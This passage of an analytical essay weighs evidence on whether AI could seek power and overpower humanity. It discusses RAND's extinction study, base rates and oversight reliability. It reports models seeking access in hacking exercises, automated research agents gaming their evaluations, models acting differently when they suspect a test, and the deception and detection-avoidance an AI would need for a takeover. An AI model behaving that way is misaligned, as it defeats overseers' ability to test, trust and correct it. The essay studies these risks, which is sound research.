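| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros probably have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly failed to find a workable attack, while Opus 5.5 mostly declined. GPT-5.5's zero may therefore reflect a lack of skill, and a more capable model with the same tendencies could behave worse. The drop from 60 percent to almost nothing in Anthropic's later models may reflect rapid progress, but those models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from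 better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. The result for GPT-6 Astra is similarly hard to interpret because its reasoning stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

This is good evidence for part of Carlsmith's argument, because a model that its developers had tried to make safe sought access and influence as a means to a narrow goal, at a stranger's expense. It provides little evidence of scheming, because nothing suggests that Mythos 5 had a plan extending beyond the exercise. The evidence also comes only from hacking exercises, where the model's assignment is to break into systems.

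### Reducing the failures that researchers can measure

Researchers have become quite good at reducing failures once they can measure them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and taking harmful actions to gain a needless advantage. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods and testing them on small open models. Each attempt used about half an hour on one chip.

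A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60 to 80 percent scored 50 percent. The agents had to improve results on several benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined these results with a geometric mean, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

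For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the improvement held when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also beat the best ideas of 28 safety researchers on all seven failures for which those 28 had proposed something. That comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, while each person submitted an idea and could not revise it. The improvements were also far from complete, and in two of the runs on flattery the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

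The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these cases but warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could manipulate the evaluation itself. They also say their approach cannot work on failures that have no benchmark because the failures are too rare or appear only in more capable models. They did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

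Rare failures are hard to rule out with any kind of testing. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 300 clean runs of Opus 5.5 are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1 percent, or somewhat more, because they repeated each scenario three times and so were not fully independent. To show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in ten million, testers would need some 30 million clean tests that resembled real use. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that the field's standards of evidence are too low for research that has to show the absence of failures. None of the ten alignment papers in his pilot sample cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is tiny and he judged the papers alone,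 but the lack of such checks matters to outsiders who have to decide how far to trust the results.

If researchers could read a model's goals directly from its weights, they would not need to test every situation. Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, and Anthropic already uses interpretability tools in audits. The blogger cheema (2026) describes the procedure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with these tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores how much an internal state, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested, affected the model's behavior. This review covers only the situations that came up in the audit, so it can supplement the evidence from tests but not replace it.

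### Whether the evidence carries over to much stronger systems

Carlsmith's premises are about systems that could overpower people. Nobody has been able to experiment on such a system, so everything ML researchers know about training comes from weaker systems. The dispute is about how far that knowledge extends to these stronger ones.

Optimists expect the alignment methods that work on current models to keep working on much more capable ones. So far, failures have appeared in weaker models first, while people could still study them, and many of the remedies have worked on larger models too. People may also be able to use each generation of AI to help control the next. In a trial by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a model two points more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 60 hours it brought the model to an alignment score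 of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If every step in capability is about that small, nobody will ever have to align a system vastly more capable than its predecessors. However, the trial covered only ten chosen failures and did not test a larger gap between models.

Pessimists reply that the decisive failure may have no earlier version to learn from. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that systems trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours, and will act on them once they are more powerful than humanity. While a system is too weak to overpower people, it has reason to behave well whether it is friendly or hostile, because people would correct it if it showed hostility. As in CoinRun, the two possible goals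 lead to the same behavior in every situation that comes up in training. The behavior differs only once the system could overpower people, and at that point they may not get another try.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The complaint has some force, because no amount of good behaviour can refute a prediction that dangerous systems will look safe until it is too late. But their argument depends on premises that people can test, namely that models understand their situation, keep the same goals across tasks and hide those goals skilfully. If researchers found that very capable models lacked one of these traits, the argument would not apply to those models. The failures recorded so far look more like clumsy overreach than patient deception, which counts somewhat against the argument.

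Researchers can try to test a model's goals, as Langosco's team did by moving the coin, by giving the model a convincing but fake opportunity to misbehave. UK AISI gave models fake opportunities to sabotage safety research and found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted it spontaneously. It also warns that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its tests might miss. Such tests work only if the model cannot tell that the opportunity is fake, and models are getting better at telling. The blogger cheema reports that in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked a suspicion that it was being tested to something it did, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. ML researchers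 could measure that effect, which would show how far the good test results can be trusted.

Overseers face a further difficulty when they cannot understand the work they are judging. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. Researchers can study a version of this problem today by having a weak model supervise a stronger one and measuring the results, but someone still has to judge whether a small gap in ability between two models resembles a large one between people and machines. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) says it is hard to put a number on whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

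Experts must therefore use judgment to decide which research will matter for stronger systems, and they agree only moderately. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced safety researchers which of two research proposals they preferred. For the 92 pairs in the final benchmark, it estimates that another experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77 percent of the time. Random guessing would match it half the time, so researchers would reach 77 percent if they recognised the preferred proposal in 54 percent of cases and guessed in the rest. The design favoured agreement, because researchers discussed their differences before giving final scores and the benchmark kept only the judgments they felt strongly about.

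The best AI model agreed with the recorded preferences 60 percent of the time, which with 92 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing. This is a reason for caution about letting AI choose which safety research to do, even if agents do well once someone has supplied a benchmark. The human figure measures only how often researchers share a preference, and nobody knows how often the proposals they prefer protect anyone.

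## Whether a hostile AI could overpower humanity

Whether a model with hostile goals could overpower humanity depends partly on the world outside the model, including its banks, armies, laboratories and eight billion people. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that power-seeking systems will do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and his fifth is that humanity will permanently lose power. Bengio's formula addresses much of the same question with D, the chance that existing defences hold. ML researchers can estimate what a model could do on a computer, but security engineers, biologists, soldiers and officials know more about what would happen as a result.

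Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to do much better: plan on its own over long periods, hide its actions, evade oversight, get into real-world systems and resist shutdown. ML researchers can test a model for all of these, but whether it can get into a real-world system depends as much on that system as on the model. A model that fails to get into a well-run bank's systems might still get into those of a small town's waterworks.

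### What security data add to a technical prediction

In 2026, AI became very good at finding flaws in software. Some people predicted a "vulnpocalypse", which Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* describes as a flood of newly discovered flaws that attackers exploit on a massive scale. The prediction starts from a fact about AI's abilities and assumes that attacks will increase along with discoveries.

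*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded security flaws for 2026 by November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck thinks AI is the main reason, though APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions changes in how organisations report flaws. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) separately examines 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, so a flaw found with AI seems about as likely to be exploited as any other.

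Someone who knows how attackers work would find this less surprising than someone who knows only what the models can do. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that criminals and state-backed hackers still rely mainly on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and old flaws, because these methods work and pay well. Attackers who can already get in this way have little use for a list of new flaws, and defenders can use the same list to fix them.

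However, if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws while the total grows, the number they exploit grows too. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the exploited share at 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025. If that was typical of the whole year, attackers started exploiting about 900 flaws in 2025. At 1.4 percent, the figure for 2026 was already about 1,400 by mid-November, an increase of roughly half. Other counts differ widely. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports that the US government's list of exploited flaws grew 37 percent faster than a year earlier. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google found an increase of almost 100 percent.

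Attackers are also getting faster. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. He warns that attacks often come months or years after publication, so it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with discovery. The security data refute the prediction that attacks rise in step with discoveries, but they do not show that AI has left the danger unchanged.

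They are an even weaker guide to what a hostile AI could do, because people have planned most attacks until now, and skilled people are scarce. RAND's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* argues that this scarcity is the main reason hacking has rarely had broad, lasting effects on a country, and that AI agents will ease the scarcity. Carrier Management (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the breach of Hugging Face took OpenAI's agents hours and would probably have taken a person weeks. The exploited share could rise if attackers no longer had to choose where to spend their time.

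ML researchers can measure how well AI agents can hack. But whether an attack by these agents would leave a country without electricity for an afternoon or a year depends on spare transformers, repair crews and how operators have connected the grid's controls. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends analogue backups for this reason. A hacker can't remotely turn a valve that a worker has to turn by hand.

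### RAND's search for a route to extinction

A global catastrophe can leave most people alive. *Extinction of the human species* cites one definition that requires ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another that requires the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. In their 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, considered only the death of every human being.

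Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread. Then they tried to refute this hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They chose three threats that people commonly regard as existential and examined how an AI might exploit each.

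| Route | The team's finding | Main obstacle | Most relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Too few warheads for so widely spread a population | Weapons physics, climate science, agriculture |
| Engineered pathogens | Possible, but the team could not say how likely | Reaching communities that isolate themselves | Biology, public health |
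| Deliberate heating of the planet | A real extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear | Making vast amounts of gas without anyone noticing | Atmospheric science, industry, monitoring |

The nuclear finding hardly depends on machine learning. Vermeer supposes that an AI has somehow gained control of all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and he still expects survivors. A better AI could not change that result unless it built many more weapons or combined the existing ones with something else.

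The finding on pathogens depends more on what AI can do, but the final obstacle to extinction is still biological and social. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave fewer than 4,000, a pandemic would have to kill all but about one person in two million, and it would have to reach people on remote islands who had closed their harbours after hearing about it.

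ML researchers can test how much a model helps with the early steps of an attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is a good reason for safeguards, since even an attack that fell far short of killing everyone would be terrible, but it does not show that anyone could reach the people on remote islands.

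The RAND study is less reassuring about global heating than its reputation suggests. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as calling global heating "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They were unsure what AI would add, because people could in principle cause such heating without it.

According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

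- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep working after the people who maintain its machines have died

ML researchers know most about the AI's objective, because it depends on what training does to a model. They can also measure persuasion in experiments, though an hour-long experiment is weak evidence about deceiving inspectors for years. Whether an AI could control physical systems depends on how people have built and guarded them. The need for maintenance is mainly a question for engineers who know power stations, data centres and robots. The researchers expect that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. This protects humanity only as long as machines need people to repair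 them, and better robots could end that need.

The study concluded that extinction by these routes is not plausible unless someone or something intends it, and that even then it would be very hard. Vermeer adds that it is not absurd to think AI could one day cause it. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. The researchers note that an adversary might combine several methods, and that a devastated population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Extinction may therefore be less difficult overall than their estimates for each separate route suggest.

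### Losing control without dying out

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND's researchers asked the wrong question. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that those who take power by force rarely kill all their subjects, because a much smaller show of strength is usually enough to end resistance. Once in control, an AI could do whatever it liked with people, over any length of time.

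This objection matters for Carlsmith's argument, because his fifth premise requires disempowerment, not extinction. That premise could be true even if RAND's study is right in every detail. But some of the obstacles in the study also apply to a takeover. If an AI needed people to run its power stations, they could strike or sabotage the equipment. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects in this way, so dependence makes control harder but not impossible. How often such resistance succeeds is a question for historians and political scientists.

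People also disagree about which outcomes count. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, defines humanity's failure to survive as dying out, nearly dying out for thousands of years, or losing the ability to make meaningful choices. This definition excludes a world in which machines hold political power but leave people free in their private lives. Carlsmith would call that world disempowered if people had lost power permanently and against their will. Predicting exactly how the machines would behave would not help an ML researcher decide which definition to use.

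### Routes that no specialist has foreseen

The Existential Risk Observatory also objects that RAND's researchers never explained why an advanced AI would limit itself to three routes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how. They compare this to a beginner playing the best chess program, who can be confident that he will lose but cannot say which moves will beat him, since a player who could predict them would play as well as the program.

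In a 2023 talk, Yudkowsky compared the problem to sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. Craftsmen might build one from detailed instructions, but the cold air would surprise them because nobody then knew the relation between pressure and temperature that makes an air conditioner work. A superintelligence might likewise use facts about physics, biology or the human mind that no specialist knows.

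These examples support the claim that a route may exist even if nobody can think of one, but they give less support to the claim that one does exist. In chess, the beginner's mistakes give the program ways to win. No amount of intelligence will beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and a chess program that starts with only a king and a pawn will lose to any competent opponent with a full set of pieces. Greater intelligence helps a player find a winning move only if one exists, and nobody knows which of these games a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would resemble.

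People who doubt that a superintelligence would win point to limits that apply to any mind. In a discussion of the Existential Risk Observatory's article, one commenter replied that a hostile AI would have only a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy that RAND had missed. Some limits come from physics. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, as small errors can in a chaotic system like the weather, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Time is another limit, because cells grow at their own pace, factories take months to build, and an experiment takes just as long however intelligent the experimenter is. People would also resist, and would change their defences once they noticed an attack.

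Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that all these limits exist and answer that they are too loose to protect humanity. Nothing in physics prevents a pandemic or a failure of the world's power grids. An AI could also avoid some delays by using existing factories and laboratories, or by hiring people to do the work. A sceptic therefore has to show that the limits take effect before an AI could overpower humanity.

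Specialists can assess whether an AI could overpower humanity by a particular route. RAND's researchers, for example, examined three routes out of an unknown number. The physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere reached a more general result, because their calculation covered every way of heating the air, including ways they had not imagined. Settling the dispute about AI would require a similar result covering every way an AI might overpower humanity, and no field has a theory from which to derive one.

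Nobody therefore has authority over the whole dispute. A biologist can say how fast a virus spreads, and a general can say how armies respond to surprise. ML researchers could add useful evidence by pitting strong and weak AI planners against each other in simulations with delays, faulty information and opponents who adapt. The results would favour the sceptics if extra skill soon stopped helping, and would support the chess comparison if its advantage kept growing. But a simulation's designers decide which moves are possible in it, and the disagreement is about unforeseen moves.

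### Whether people would notice and intervene

The checkpoints argument avoids much of this problem, because its early checkpoints come before any superintelligence exists. People could decline to build the system, or refuse to give it control of the economy or weapons. The later checkpoints are less useful if the usual case for concern is right. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise that case, a superintelligence could probably anticipate and counter attempts to control it.

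People can use a checkpoint only if they notice that they have reached it. ML researchers and security staff are the right people to ask about this, because they know how well monitoring catches a model that exceeds its instructions and how often a model behaves better because it suspects a test. People also have to notice quickly. If agents can break into a company in a few hours, a security team that needs a day to investigate will find out too late to prevent it.

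Even if people notice that an AI system is dangerous, someone must have the authority to stop it and be willing to accept the consequences. Switching off a chatbot annoys its users and loses the company money. Switching off a system that schedules operations in hundreds of hospitals could kill patients, and its managers might reasonably want more proof first. As people come to depend on a system, switching it off becomes harder to justify, even if the off switch works. Engineers can test the switch, but emergency planners, regulators and people who have closed a plant during a crisis know more about whether anyone would use it. When RAND explores scenarios in which AI controls robots, drones and water or power supplies, it brings in strategists, economists and political scientists as well as technologists.

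The checkpoints argument is strongest if developers can recognise that a system will become dangerous before it does. If its abilities grow gradually and tests detect them, people will have several chances to stop. If tests miss an important ability, or a company develops the system in secret, people may pass several checkpoints without knowing it. ML research can help show how abilities grow and whether tests detect them, but even a perfect test would not show what governments and companies would do with the result.

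### Four ways for humanity to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne identify four ways humanity might survive AI, which they treat as layers of protection. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but humanity survives as long as at least one layer works.

"AI Survival Stories" uses the term "technical plateau" for the possibility that scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. The paper gives three reasons to doubt that this will protect humanity: AI may improve itself, a great deal of talent and money goes into AI, and systems of roughly human intelligence might already be dangerous. Machine learning researchers know the most about the barriers, though they cannot promise that nobody will ever overcome them. How much power a merely human-level system could gain is a question for other fields, because it depends on how many copies run and what people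 let them control.

Humanity could also ban research towards such systems, which the authors call a cultural plateau. A ban would take worldwide agreement, although every country has a reason to want the benefits for itself. They suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban, but the breach of Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks, which is far short of a global ban. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes several scenarios for governing AI and what would have to be true for each to work. Diplomats and arms inspectors can assess many of those conditions.

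Judging whether a ban could last still takes some ML expertise. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has, a training run that needs 90,000 chips today will need about 10,000 in two years. Inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites. An ML researcher can tell them how small those sites could be, but ML expertise doesn't help predict whether a government would let inspectors in.

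In the alignment layer, AI becomes extremely powerful but has goals that keep it from destroying humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still expect conflict, because resources are scarce and because people plan to control AI systems, which may not want to be controlled. Which goals AI systems would have is a question for ML research. Economists and political scientists have long studied whether two parties with different goals would fight or make a deal, but never with one party so much stronger than the other.

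The remaining layer is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity. The authors object that arbitrarily powerful systems would require arbitrarily reliable safeguards. This demand is extreme over the few thousand years they consider. If oversight had a 0.1 percent chance of failing fatally each year, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years would be 63 percent. At 0.01 percent a year, it would be about 10 percent. These figures assume that the annual risk stays constant, but people might improve their safeguards, or AI might become too capable for them. ML researchers and safety engineers can estimate how reliable monitoring is this year, but no one has the expertise to estimate how reliable it will be in the year 3000.

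The overall risk also depends on whether the layers fail together. If each of the four has a 30 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.8 percent. Suppose instead that the world is equally likely to be calm, with each layer failing 10 percent of the time, or fiercely competitive, with each failing 50 percent of the time. The average for each layer is still 30 percent, but the chance that all four fail rises to 3.1 percent. Competition could plausibly weaken several layers at once, because a country that fears a rival may refuse a ban, shorten alignment testing and cut back on oversight. Four specialists who each judged one layer correctly could therefore underestimate the danger almost fourfold by multiplying their answers.

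## What history and base rates can show

A forecaster can ask how often comparable events have ended in catastrophe, instead of multiplying estimates for separate premises. That frequency is the base rate, and the set of comparable events is the reference class. Insurers use base rates when they price a driver's policy from the crashes of similar drivers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. But people disagree about what AI is comparable to.

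### One event, several base rates

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the reference class problem with a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid, including nine of the ten former Boy Scouts and two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent if we class him with the whole crowd, 10 percent with the Scouts and 33 percent with the Canadians. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects people who think of probabilities as degrees of belief as well as those who define them as frequencies.

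Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. If a hospital's two models disagree about thousands of patients, it can see which of those patients fall ill again and correct the model that did worse. An AI catastrophe is a single case, so nobody can correct a badly chosen reference class in this way.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives two opposite base rates for the risk that AI kills everyone. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0 percent. But an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and according to the post, the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk of about 100 percent.

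Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did the arithmetic more carefully. For new technologies, he counted past inventions that people at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, but a record of zero does not prove that the risk is zero. He therefore used a standard statistical method that starts from a 50 percent estimate and lowers it with each harmless case. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate is

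1 / (2 + 2n).

His figures imply about ten categories of threatening invention, which gives an estimate of 1/22, or 4.5 percent. Counting every invention separately gives about 91 inventions and an estimate of 1/184, or 0.5 percent. Another common method uses 1 / (2 + n), where n is the number of categories or inventions, and roughly doubles both estimates. Because the data contain no extinctions, the result depends mostly on how one counts and what starting assumption one uses. The estimate also assumes that AI is no more dangerous than the average invention on the list. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out that being a technology is not enough to put AI far above the base rate. Anyone who expects worse from AI has to name a property that the earlier inventions lacked, such as pursuing goals of its own.

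People who call AI safety researchers doomsday prophets group AI with past predictions of apocalypse. No reliable count of these exists, but if there had been 200, Freitas-Groff's formula would give a probability of 0.25 percent. This assumes that a warning based on experiments deserves no more trust than one based on scripture. The record is also one-sided, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. *Memetic Judo #1* calls the argument valid but weak. Warnings of lesser disasters have a mixed record, and Astral Codex Ten notes that needless panics, such as the one about violent video games, are as easy to list as ignored dangers, such as tobacco.

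Freitas-Groff uses past extinctions to estimate the risk from the arrival of a more capable species. About half of all large animal species died out after humans reached their lands, so if AI is to people as people were to mammoths, the prior for human extinction is 50 percent. But humans are only one of eight living great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight gives 6.25 percent, and averaging over some 450 primate species gives 0.11 percent. Carlsmith similarly observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

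| What AI counts as | Record | Implied chance of human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A category of threatening invention | About 10, no extinctions | 4.5% |
| A single threatening invention | About 91, no extinctions | 0.5% |
| A predicted apocalypse | 200 (an invented number), no extinctions | 0.25% |
| A newcomer like humans | Half of large animal species lost | 50% |
| A newcomer like the average great ape | The same losses, divided by 8 | 6.25% |
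| A newcomer like the average primate | The same losses, divided by 450 | 0.11% |

Averaging the classes does not remove the problem, because the result depends on which mean is used, and no historical fact determines that choice. Freitas-Groff's overall figure for extinction within fifty years is 3.75 percent with an arithmetic mean and 0.03 percent with a geometric mean. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50 percent and 0.005 percent is about 25 percent, because the larger number dominates, while the geometric mean, which he calculates from the odds, is 0.7 percent.

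Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI catastrophe has no usable reference class. In their view, we cannot learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The spread in the table supports them on precise numbers. But their objection applies equally to a sceptic who infers from the history of technology that catastrophe is very unlikely. It does not undermine their own comparison of AI with electricity, because that comparison is about how fast organisations adopt new tools, and history offers many examples of that.

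### Slow change and more capable species

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger describes two starting points that lie behind much of the disagreement. One is that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The other is that humans drove other species extinct when they arrived, so something more capable than humans could do the same to us.

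The evidence for slow change is good but covers a short period. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for well over a century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. But for most of recorded history it hardly grew anywhere, so someone in 1750 who relied on the past would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution. Single technologies can also move much faster than the economy. The bombing of Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. This record suggests that any given decade will probably be undramatic, but it doesn't rule out a dramatic one.

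Humans affected other species slowly, with the large animals disappearing over tens of thousands of years. Freitas-Groff therefore tried two ways of measuring time for AI. If AI changes the world at the pace of a biological species, it causes no extinctions in its first fifty years. If time is measured by how much computation AI has done, compared with all human brains up to the time of those extinctions, the 50 percent figure becomes about 12 percent within ten years and stays at 50 percent within fifty. ML researchers can help estimate the computation, but which measure applies depends largely on how long it takes to build factories or persuade people, and they have no special authority on that.

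An evolutionary biologist could say whether intelligence drove the other species out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* attributes the loss of large animals to human hunting, though *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* disputes this for North America. The losses were most severe where modern humans were the first humans of any kind to arrive, and milder in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had long lived alongside humans. People are also living alongside weaker AI before any superhuman system exists, which is mildly reassuring. But those animals had many thousands of generations to adapt, while people may have a few decades or less.

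Hunting is also the wrong mechanism for AI, which has no use for people as food. AI would be more likely to compete with people for land and energy. According to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to cause extinctions. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* finds that global extinctions through competition have been relatively rare. The danger is greatest when the newcomer is highly competitive, similar to the natives, free of its natural enemies and intensively cultivated. Companies are cultivating AI intensively, but AI resembles people much more in its abilities than in what it needs to survive. Freitas-Groff replies that hunting and competition are both cases of a species expanding without regard to its neighbours. That is a fair description of the danger,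 but it means giving up the claim that the frequencies also apply to AI.

Neanderthals look like the closest precedent, because they were intelligent and disappeared as modern humans spread. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to rate how much various factors had contributed to the disappearance, on a scale from 0 to 6. Small population size averaged 4.44, and modern humans' cognitive advantages averaged 2.19. The researchers were deeply divided about competition. In a comment on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff says that perhaps one of about 18 human species died out because of *Homo sapiens*, since climate change or interbreeding seems to explain most of the other disappearances. That would make the base rate about 6 percent, not 100. Eight billion people are also much harder to displace than a few scattered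 bands of Neanderthals.

An ML researcher can question whether AI resembles a species. Wild animals feed and reproduce on their own, and natural selection favours those that spread. Companies train models to be useful and decide how many copies to run, so models may have more in common with domesticated animals, which have never driven out their breeders. But people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. Researchers can test whether models try to copy themselves or resist shutdown. If capable models regularly did either without being instructed to, the comparison with a wild species would be much stronger.

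The species analogy is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence for the weaker claim that a more capable newcomer can end up controlling what happens to others without intending to harm them.

### Which half of an analogy is technical

A historical analogy combines a claim about why something happened in the past with a claim that AI is similar in the relevant way. ML researchers are experts only on the second claim.

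| Analogy | Technical claim about AI | Historical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Training controls a model's goals as loosely as natural selection controlled ours | People came to want things that do not serve reproduction |
| European conquest | AI could gain a large lead in technology and strategy | Small forces won because of such a lead |
| Nuclear weapons | AI stays under its owners' control, and inspectors can detect its development | Deterrence and treaties have prevented nuclear war |
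| Electrification | AI is of little use until people reorganise work around it | Reorganising factories took decades |

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution. They argue that natural selection favoured whatever led to more offspring, yet people invented contraception, so a training process can produce agents that want something other than what it rewarded. The historical facts are hardly in doubt. The comparison with machine learning is weaker, because selection acts on genes and leaves most learning to each individual's lifetime, whereas training adjusts a network's weights directly and developers choose the examples. ML researchers are best placed to judge how much these differences matter, and the experiments on goal misgeneralisation are better evidence than the analogy.

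In the analogy between AI takeover and European conquest, the doubtful part is the history. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued in a 2020 essay that such cases show how a small group with a modest advantage can take over a large society. But the Inca had just fought a civil war. In Mexico, smallpox killed a large part of the population, and Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies when he took the Aztec capital. If alliances mattered more than steel and horses, the lesson for AI is about the people who might help it, a subject political historians know better than engineers do.

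People use nuclear weapons to argue that humanity can live with a dangerous technology. Karger cites the question of how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War as an example of a disagreement that goes deeper than AI. The absence of nuclear war doesn't settle the question, because even with a 1 percent chance of war every year since 1945, the world would have had a 44 percent chance of avoiding one for 81 years. Historians can narrow the range of plausible estimates by studying near misses. The technical differences between nuclear weapons and AI are clearer, since a warhead has no goals, and anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them.

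The history of electrification supports the expectation of slow change. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, almost two decades after the first power stations, and did not supply about half until around 1920. AI may spread faster if agents can do some of the reorganising that adoption requires.

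### Whether small disasters would prompt a response in time

Many sceptics accept that AI will cause accidents but expect people to learn from them before anything irreversible happens. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that if AI improves gradually, people will probably see mild versions of a safety problem before extreme ones. The incidents of 2026 fit his prediction, but a model that hid its goals until it could win would not show mild versions of the problem first.

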